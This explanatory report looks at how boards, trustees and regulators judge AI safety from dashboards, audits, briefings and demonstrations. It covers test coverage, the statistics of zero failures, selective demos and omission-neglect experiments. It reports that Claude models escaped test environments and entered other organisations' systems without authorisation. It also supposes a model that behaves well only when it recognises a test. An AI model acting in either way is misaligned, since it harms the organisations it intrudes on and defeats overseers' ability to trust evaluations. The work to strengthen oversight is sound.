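# How non-expert overseers are informed or misled by AI safety dashboards and demonstrations

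## Who oversees AI developers without technical training, and what they are shown

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are accountable, at least on paper, to directors, trustees, regulators and legislators. Most of these people are non-expert overseers, meaning they cannot check the technical evidence about an AI system themselves. They have authority over a developer or its products, and they exercise it based on summaries, reports, briefings and live demonstrations prepared by others, often people the developer pays. Some overseers are also fiduciaries, who are legally required to act in the interest of others, or of a stated mission, whether or not they understand the science.

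In December 2026 six companies promised to give such people more information. Representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines under a safety accord that the companies had signed in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

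The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier (the most advanced) models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the risks they pose, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

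All of this is voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as leaving open a tougher federal regime. For now, the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

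The gap matters most for the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the point still holds. Stan also observes that the auditors have no set deadline. A board committee could meet in late January and confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards without seeing any audit findings.

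### The overseers and their powers

OpenAI's overseers have the strongest formal power. Its commercial arm is a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes a Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, this committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee therefore has to find its own reason to intervene, sometimes when every threshold is reported as met.

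At Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026, the comparable body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is further removed from the evidence. The Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders control general shareholder votes, and therefore the other three seats. The trustees have power over directors rather than over models, so they have to judge whether the directors are judging safety well while two steps removed from any test result. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to contain any explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

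State governments have more conventional powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (their own rules for testing and releasing models), protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). State officials therefore mainly read what developers write about themselves under the California and New York laws, while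 Illinois officials will also have an independent auditor's account.

Some of these overseers are experts. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is a professor of machine learning. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and sits on the committee, is a well-known researcher on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The committee still needs good summaries, because its other members also vote and must decide how far to rely on their expert colleagues about evidence they cannot check themselves. The experts also work from what the company gives them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano presents his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asks the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior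 and results". That standard is sensible, but it is hard to apply for anyone who lacks the means to verify those results.

Time also limits oversight. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes directors as serving part-time, meeting periodically and relying heavily on the information that management presents to them. Even an expert could not rerun a developer's tests between two quarterly meetings. Public officials have even less access. According to Duball, Trump said after the signing that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

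It is hard to establish how much directors in general know about AI. The best recent figure is indirect and comes from PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers roughly 600 directors of US public companies. Only 27% of them rated specialised expertise, in fields such as cybersecurity, AI or sustainability, as very important when they next choose a board member, while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture and ways of working. These figures suggest that boards are in no hurry to close the gap in their AI knowledge, but they don't measure how wide it is. PwC adds that directors recognise AI as their leading capability challenge. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports from a PwC survey that directors do not understand how the technology works, and the *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz,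 2026), from the insurance broker WTW, concludes that many boards lack AI skills. None of this evidence is specific to AI developers, whose directors may well know more.

### Four kinds of material

Overseers form their view of a system's safety from dashboards, written reports, expert briefings or demonstrations, usually more than one of these.

A dashboard is a one-page or one-screen summary of safety measures, often with scores or colours. The committees due to meet in January 2027 could receive one with a row for each of the five December commitments and a traffic-light rating (a red, amber or green mark for performance against a target) beside each. If the company had kept its promises, five green marks would be accurate even if the auditor had not yet opened a file. PwC's survey is not about model safety, but one of its pages shows how this format can mislead a careful reader. Under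 "Key findings at a glance", the share of directors who cite insufficient expertise as a reason for replacing a fellow board member rises from 21% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. A note beneath gives the base for 2026 as 299 people, about half the sample, because only directors who already wanted to replace somebody were asked the question. A reader who skips the note will think that four in ten of all the directors surveyed consider a colleague's expertise insufficient.

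Written reports have room for such qualifications. The best-known type in this field is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Developers also report incidents. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino connects these and similar disclosures from OpenAI and Meta with the accord's language on hacking. Such reports can describe what happened, in what order and with what safeguards in place, but this detail makes them long, and a part-time director may read only the first page.

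In an expert briefing, a specialist tells the overseers what the evidence means. For example, according to the White House statement on the 3 December meeting, officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies concerning cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A legislator who hears this gets the conclusion without the reasoning. The assessment also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it would still be true if the threat were slow but affected everyone, or sudden but limited to a few banks.

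In a demonstration, a presenter shows a system doing something, live or in a recording, as evidence of what it can or will do. For example, an engineer might show a safety committee that a model refuses a request for help with a nerve agent. The members have then seen the safeguard work once, on a request the engineer picked. A demonstration can also serve as a warning, as when a tester has a model break into a practice network while officials watch.

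### Trust, tests and coverage

All this material is meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust in a claim that is as strong as the evidence warrants. Blanket suspicion fails this standard just as blanket confidence does, because a committee that disbelieves everything will block safe releases and be unable to tell a serious alarm from a trivial one. Observers can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. A safety committee makes too few large decisions for such a count, and the disasters it worries about are rare or have never happened, so observers can instead check whether its confidence changes with the evidence.

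In a footnote to his statement, Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He adds that these numbers express subjective belief and do not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates. A director who sees "4%" on a slide without that caveat may take it for a measurement and trust it more than Christiano does.

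Much of this evidence comes from safety evaluations, which are tests meant to find out whether an AI system can or will do something harmful. One test might show that a model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, but it takes another to learn whether the model would do so unprompted during an ordinary task.

No matter how many tests a developer runs, a lay reader also needs to know their coverage, which is the share of the relevant hazards, settings and system versions that the tests have examined. The accord names four dangers: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. If customers will use a model in five settings, from a plain chat window to an agent with access to company files, and the developer will release three versions over the year, there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. If testers examine 12 of them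 and the model passes each time, the pass rate is 100% and the coverage is 20%. Both figures are correct, but a dashboard is much more likely to show the pass rate.

Real coverage figures are never this simple. Some combinations matter far more than others, so testing 20% of them might cover most of the danger or hardly any of it. The denominator also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of when drawing up the list. Even a rough list of the untested combinations is still useful, particularly to a body such as OpenAI's committee, which has the power to halt a model that has met every threshold. Its members can hardly use that power well if they know only about the tests that the model passed.

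### Four senses of "untested"

A cell can be empty for several reasons, and even when filled it can contain less information than it appears to. The word "untested" covers four situations that need different remedies.

| Sense of "untested" | Example | What an overseer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | Nobody has checked whether the model will help a user design a chemical weapon. | The test |
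| Tried only on another version or setting | Testers examined the March version in a chat window. Customers will get the June version, with access to the web and their files. | The same test on the June version, with that access |
| Tried with a test too weak to find the problem | The model gives out dangerous instructions about once in a thousand requests. Testers made a hundred requests. | More attempts, or more skilful ones |
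| Tried but not reported | Testers found that the model could break into a company's network. The finding fell outside the agreed scope of the report. | The result |

In every row of the table except the top one, a director who asks "Have you tested for this?" can get a truthful yes. Weak tests are probably the hardest for a layperson to spot, because they produce a passing result. In the table's example, a test of a hundred requests would find no dangerous answers about nine times in ten (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and the testers could report that in good faith. Even the testers can miss differences in setting. When Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments, they were no longer confined to the setting the tests were meant to examine.

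When a result goes unreported, somebody already knows it. Desai describes how this might happen in an audit. An evaluator finds a serious vulnerability, and the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. If the developer prevails, the board committee receives a favourable report on the remaining controls. Its members cannot tell from that report whether the evaluator found a fault in the vulnerable part of the system or never examined it.

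## What a reader may infer from passed tests, silence and a successful demonstration

A committee that receives a favourable report can work out how much confidence the report justifies. It needs some rough estimates and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Few directors would do this calculation in a meeting, but the results provide a standard for judging what real readers conclude from the same material.

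### Passed tests and coverage

Suppose a model faces ten hazards, each with an independent 10% chance of hiding a serious flaw. A test finds 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. The developer tests six of the hazards, and the model passes all six tests. How likely is it that at least one serious flaw remains?

Take a single tested hazard first. Among 1,000 hazards like it, 100 have a flaw, of which the test catches 80 and misses 20. The 900 sound ones all pass. That makes 920 passes, 20 of them undeserved, so a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%. The four untested hazards stay at 10%. The chance that all ten are sound is therefore

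0.978^6 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.876 × 0.656 ≈ 0.575,

which leaves a chance of about 42% that something is seriously wrong. A reader who forgets the untested hazards works out only the first factor and arrives at about 12%.

| What the developer has done | Chance that at least one serious flaw remains |
|---|---|
| Tested nothing | 65% |
| Tested six hazards and passed | 42% |
| Tested six hazards with a perfect test and passed | 34% |
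| Tested all ten hazards with the 80% test and passed | 20% |

In this example, extending an ordinary test to the four neglected hazards helps more than perfecting the test on the other six. That would change if the neglected hazards were trivial.

Real hazards are not independent. A developer who was careful about six of them was probably careful about the rest, and if so, 42% is too high. But the tests can also share a weakness. If there is initially a 10% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well whenever it takes one, the figure rises to 46%. After the six passes, that 10% chance becomes 15%, because such a model is certain to pass.

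An overseer is least likely to have the 80% figure, the share of flaws the test catches. If the test catches only half, the 42% becomes 53%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends measuring this share with a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model they know has the dangerous capability and count how often they bring it out. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

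### Zero failures

Many safety tests count the harmful answers to several hundred similar requests, and the count is often zero. By the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations.

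If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A model that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials only about one time in twenty, and a worse model would do so less often. So if 300 trials produce no failures, we can infer with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

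That 1% is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the habit of using such limits in later decisions for the sake of caution, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends that analysts combine the absence of observed failures with whatever else they know and present the full range of uncertainty. That seems right for a committee with good background evidence, but for a new kind of model there may be little such evidence, and experts may disagree about what it implies.

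Even a low limit on the failure rate can permit a lot of harm when a model handles many requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. A model that answers a million requests a day could pass 300 trials and still produce nearly 10,000 failures daily.

Detecting rare harms takes far larger tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a run with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.57%. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%, and about 30,000 if the rate were one in ten thousand. The number of prompts needed also depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even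 odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would want 915 prompts without a failure to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

A clean result is still evidence, but its strength depends on the failure rates being compared. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result raises those odds by only about 3%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

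The rule also requires independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use, because passing them limits the failure rate only for the kinds of request tested. A model could pass every test and still fail most of the time in use if all the harm lies in requests that testers hardly ever make but customers make constantly. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users,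 so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks match the requests of real attackers. A model may also have seen the test items during training, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns. It might then refuse a request in the familiar wording but comply when the wording is new.

The rule of three covers failures that testers know how to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses types of failure nobody has yet seen. Its method builds on a technique for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. Testers run the system on tasks, note each new type of failure, such as leaking a password or deleting a database, and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce another new type. The limit remains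 valid even if they check it repeatedly and stop when it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The basic version again assumes that the tasks come from real use, though Li and colleagues extend it to cases where test tasks differ from real use in known ways. The method limits only the probability of a new type of failure, so a committee would still have to ask how bad one could be.

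### Selected demonstrations

Suppose a committee thinks a safeguard is equally likely to block 90% or 30% of dangerous requests. An engineer shows the committee a single test, and the safeguard blocks the request. That result is three times as probable if the safeguard blocks 90% of requests as it is if the safeguard blocks 30%. With this likelihood ratio of 3, the committee's confidence in the 90% rate should rise from 50% to 75%.

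Suppose the engineer made ten attempts beforehand and brings a recording of one that worked. The poor safeguard fails all ten times with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the engineer would have a success to show in 97% of cases. With the good safeguard, the engineer would almost always have one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03, and the committee's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%. Selecting from fewer attempts also weakens the evidence. The ratio is 1.9 if the engineer picked from two attempts, 1.5 from three and 1.2 from five. Choosing an easy request weakens it in much the same way.

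The members usually don't know how many attempts there were. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this situation, with one party running extra experiments in private and then choosing which results to reveal. A reader who assumes that nothing is missing holds what the paper calls a naive belief, which is 75% in the example above. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), by the economist Milgrom, describes a similar predicament for investors. It opens with a firm that presents audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology to possible buyers of its shares.

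A full tally would be far more informative than any single success. Eight successes and two failures, for example, would favour the good safeguard by about 134 to 1. But it is hard to know that the tally is complete. In the model in Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, the presenter can prove every result shown but not that there were no others. A committee can partly solve this problem by choosing the request and watching the first attempt.

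Showing only selected attempts matters much less when the question is whether a system can do something at all. If a tester shows the one attempt in ten in which a model broke into a practice network, and can reproduce it, the model has that ability. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for such a finding at one divided by the chance of a false positive, so a 1% chance gives a ratio of 100. The demonstration doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but an attacker who can keep trying may not need a high success rate.

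### Silence

If a developer publishes results for six hazards and nothing for the other four, a reader could leave those four at 10% each, as in the first calculation, or assume something much worse. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument for the second option.

Suppose five developers have each run the same safety test, and their scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. They may publish their scores or keep quiet, but they cannot lie. If all five keep quiet, a reader assumes the average, 3, for each of them. The developers with 4 and 5 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent ones is now 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, so the reader can infer its score.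 Economists call this process unraveling. It implies that regulators need not require disclosure, provided that claims can be verified and disclosure takes little money or effort.

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for AI safety.

- Readers can verify what developers disclose. A director cannot rerun the test, and the December accord does not define what makes an auditor independent.
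- Disclosure costs little. Details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker, and a frank account of a flaw could help someone suing the company. A silent developer may therefore have a respectable reason.
- Readers respond to small differences. A board often just approves or rejects. If it approves any developer whose expected score is at least 2.5, all five can keep quiet, be treated as 3s and get approval, and the best has nothing to gain by publishing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines how a limited choice of actions lets informed parties hold back in this way.
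- Readers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion, which the laboratory subjects of Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, often failed to do.
- The developer has the information, and the reader knows it.

The last assumption causes the most trouble. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a result it disliked. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models in which unraveling fails because the reader doesn't know how much evidence exists and a party without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

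Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the developer publishes every pass and hides every failure. If the reader is certain that the developer tested a given hazard, silence means there is a flaw. If the chance that the developer ran the test is 90%, silence implies a 48% chance of a flaw. If it is 50%, the chance of a flaw is 17%, not far above the initial 10%. But applying 17% to each of the four unreported hazards raises the chance of at least one serious flaw somewhere in the model from 42% to 58%.

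A committee therefore benefits from knowing which tests the developer has run, even if it cannot see the results. With a complete list, it could treat an unreported result as a sign that the test went badly, rather than wondering whether the test was run at all. A developer could avoid that inference by running fewer tests. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite on sellers who choose not to gather data on their products because buyers might later demand to see it. Disclosure rules therefore work best when developers are also required to test.

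### Judging the experts

Most overseers will leave such calculations to an expert and then have to decide whether to believe the expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard account of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that could settle the disagreement. The novice can look at five things: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

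A novice usually cannot judge whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks a novice can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, and can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. He is wary of this sign because a well-coached speaker may sound better informed than a real authority.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an evaluator is three times as likely to call a system safe when it is safe as when it is not. If two such evaluators work separately and both call the system safe, the combined likelihood ratio is 9. If the second just adopts the first one's conclusion, the ratio stays at 3, no matter how many others do the same. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because they certify that established experts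 found the holder competent.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Goldman suggests that track record may be the best sign. A layperson in 2001 could not calculate the date of an eclipse many years away, but anyone outside on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

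Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that it takes expertise to use Goldman's signs well. Industry advocates can out-argue honest scientists. Sensible researchers rely on one another all the time, so only an insider can tell healthy dependence from groupthink. In long disputes, each side has professors, accuses the other of financial motives, and contests the record. Levy accepts that people use the signs, but believes that the signs only extend trust from institutions a person already trusts to new people and claims. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will then trust the wrong people and claims too. Levy would rather improve the institutions, so that the signals laypeople see match reliability more closely.

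In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. If he is right, a novice has somewhat more reason than Goldman allows to consider how many experts hold a view. The objection doesn't affect the example of the two evaluators, because we assumed there that the second adds no judgment of her own, but a committee will rarely know that about real evaluators.

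Levy's criticism is more serious for members of the public than for directors, because a board can commission work from experts as well as listen to them. It can find out who pays an evaluator, who can dismiss them and who decides what they may publish. It can give two evaluators separate access to the model, so that their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had only read the same company slides. It can also send one expert's objection to another in writing and see whether they answer, though it may need a third expert to judge the answer. Nearly everyone who briefs a board will have good credentials, so credentials are mainly useful for excluding people with no relevant training.

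Track records are scarce in a field this young, but a board can start one. Before each release, it could ask the company's safety staff and the outside evaluator to write down how many incidents of each kind they expect in the next six months, then compare the forecasts with what happens. Directors need no technical training to make this comparison, provided they agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. After a few releases, they would have some idea whose forecasts of common failures to trust. They would learn much less about anyone's judgment of rare disasters, because six months will usually pass without a catastrophe whether its probability was forecast at 1% or 0.01%.

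## Experiments on noticing missing information

Readers must notice that information is missing before they can work out what its absence implies. For example, a director who learns that a model passed six tests must first notice that there were ten hazards to test for. Psychologists have studied this step mostly by asking people to judge cameras, bicycles and cars. They have found that people often show "omission neglect", meaning they don't notice that relevant information is missing, so their judgments are too extreme or too confident.

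Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992), in *The role of prior knowledge and missing information in multiattribute evaluation*, gave people with different levels of knowledge about cameras either a few or many favourable facts about one camera. People with low or moderate knowledge liked the camera as much after a few facts as after many, and were just as confident, although they considered the missing facts important. They gave more moderate ratings only when something alerted them to the missing facts. Experts were less prone to overlooking them.

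### How a description sets the criteria

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) ran three further experiments to find out why, reported in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*. They suggest that most people have only a vague sense of the many things that matter in a bicycle or a car. The description brings some of these to mind, and readers then use them as their criteria. A product therefore looks good to buyers who take their criteria from its advertisement.

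In the first experiment, 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Half read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and the others read about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the experimenters took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had seen. Whether the comments praised or criticised the bicycle made no significant difference.

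The gap shrank as knowledge of bicycles rose. The 91 students who did worst on a bicycle quiz averaged 2.31 and 1.00. The 18 who did best averaged 2.22 and 1.78, a gap that was not statistically significant. Eighteen experts are too few to show that expertise removes the bias.

The second experiment tested whether a comparison helps people notice missing information. All 83 students read the price of a compact car and three good points about it, and 37 of them also read about a second car with six different good points. Students who saw only the first car treated its three attributes as more important than the six absent ones. Those who saw both cars gave the two sets equal importance, and they rated the first car at 0.66 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 1.29 among those who saw it alone. The second car may have shown students what the first description left out, or it may just have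 made the first car look worse, a kind of effect that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

The third experiment is more useful for anyone designing a safety report, because it varied only the list of attributes that participants saw. Ninety-eight business students read three good things about a car and then divided 100 percentage points of importance among the attributes on a list. One group's list had nine attributes, including the three they had read about, and the other group's had only those three. Both lists ended with "all other attributes".

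Students with the long list gave the three known attributes 34.7% of the total. Had those with the short list kept the missing six in mind, they would have put about 65% under "all other attributes". They put 19% there and gave the three known attributes 80.8%. They also liked the car much more, rating it at 1.65 against 0.31. (The paper prints these two means in reverse order, but its wording makes clear which is which.)

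The same thing happens with lists of dangers. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues took their method from a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. When Fischhoff and colleagues cut the list from six faults to three, people should have moved the probability of the removed faults to "all other problems", but they gave much of it to the three faults that remained. An "other risks" line at the bottom of a safety dashboard would probably do little to remind a committee of the risks left off the list.

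The evidence that criteria drive the ratings is decent but not conclusive. In the third experiment, the link between the weights and the ratings was weak once the analysis controlled for the length of the list (p = 0.11). The second car and the long list lowered students' ratings but did not significantly reduce their confidence.

Readers may also have a sensible reason for giving weight to what they see, because people in ordinary conversation expect a speaker to mention what matters most. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the bias, since experts would presumably expect the same of a speaker and yet showed less of it. But a director who trusts management may well read a board paper this way, and would then be most likely to be misled when management has chosen what to include for other reasons.

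### Replications and contrary results

Frank Kardes is an author of both of these papers and of much of the later work on omission neglect, so results from other groups are valuable. The best of these is *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 1,261 American adults that repeated an earlier study by the same team. Participants read about a school whose water supply was running out and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group read a neutral fact and three arguments for each side. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

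People who read half the arguments considered their information just as adequate as people who read all of them did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. Their recommendations depended heavily on what they had read. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging favoured it, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who read only the case against.

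Some participants then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell slightly, from 71 to 67, and many changed their minds. Gehlbach and colleagues report that, overall, they favoured a merger about as often as the control group. But 64% of those who had first read the case for merging still wanted to merge, and 68% of those who had first read the case against still wanted to keep the schools separate, so a late correction helps less than a complete account at the start.

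Gehlbach and colleagues raise the obvious objection that participants could not have known that anyone had withheld half the arguments. This limits what the study shows about irrationality, but overseers are often in the same position.

Older research found that people do sometimes penalise missing information. *More than Meets the Eye* (Johnson and Levin, 1985) found that people rated televisions less favourably the more information was missing from the descriptions. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that people who see several descriptions of different lengths can compare them. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues note that incomplete descriptions generally lower ratings when the same person judges several products, but not when each person judges one. Overseers usually see one developer's report on one model, so they are less likely to penalise gaps.

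Two proposed remedies have weaker support, and neither is well enough established to guide how a board meeting is planned. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people notice more omissions when they think concretely or about the near future. This draws on construal level theory, which links distance in time or space to abstract thinking. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with 6,513 participants in all, and 19 failed to replicate. It is unclear whether Pfeiffer's experiments would replicate. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reports that people in a good mood notice more omissions, but its first experiment had only 39 students.

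### Settling the criteria first

If people take their criteria from the descriptions they read, they should notice missing information better when they settle their criteria first. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*. In the one experiment that included a group given no criteria, students chose between two air conditioners or postponed the choice to collect more information. The descriptions covered four attributes. Some students had first read a buying guide to eight attributes that the descriptions left out.

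Afterwards, all participants divided 100 points of importance between the four attributes shown and "all other attributes". Those who had just read the guide gave the missing attributes 20.2 points, compared with 14.8 among those who never saw it. This modest improvement hardly affected their decisions. With the guide, 49% of participants postponed the choice, compared with 46% without it.

A third group read the guide and chose a week later. Their score for missing attributes was 14.2, no better than if they had never read it. Yet they were the most confident of the three groups, at 6.87 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 for students without the guide and 5.18 for those who had just read it. Only 30% postponed the choice. Hernandez and colleagues think these students remembered having learned something but not what it was, and their experiment on portable grills, with 238 adults,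 supports this. Participants picked the five features they considered most important. Those tested immediately could identify 4.5 of the five on average, while those tested a week later could identify only 2.3.

Around half of the participants due to return after a week did not, and those who did may have been unusually confident. Even so, the lesson is easy for a committee to apply. If it lists the hazards it wants to hear about in October and reads the results in January, it should have the list in front of it when it reads them.

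### Drawing conclusions from silence

Readers who notice that information is missing can still draw the wrong conclusion from its absence. Experiments by Jin and colleagues isolate this problem, because participants always knew when information had been withheld. The researchers recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play 45 rounds of a game in anonymous pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number, knowing that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report it.

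The payoffs gave the two players conflicting interests. A receiver earned 110 units for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that was off by one, and progressively less for larger errors. A sender earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5 and 90 if the receiver guessed 4, whatever the true number was. By the unraveling argument, senders should report every number except 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

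Senders came fairly close to this. In the version where players kept the same role and got no feedback, senders reported 97% of 5s, 82% of 3s, 42% of 2s and 11% of 1s. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.73, but receivers guessed 2.24 on average. Someone who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3, so receivers made about 60% of the adjustment they should have. The researchers estimated that most individuals were either almost fully sceptical of silence or hardly sceptical at all.

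Senders understood receivers better than the reverse. In the same version, senders estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. A sender with a 2 therefore did slightly better by staying silent.

| Version of the game | Average number withheld | Average guess | Overestimate in the last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.59 |
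| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.42 |
| Changing roles, feedback after every round | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.03 |

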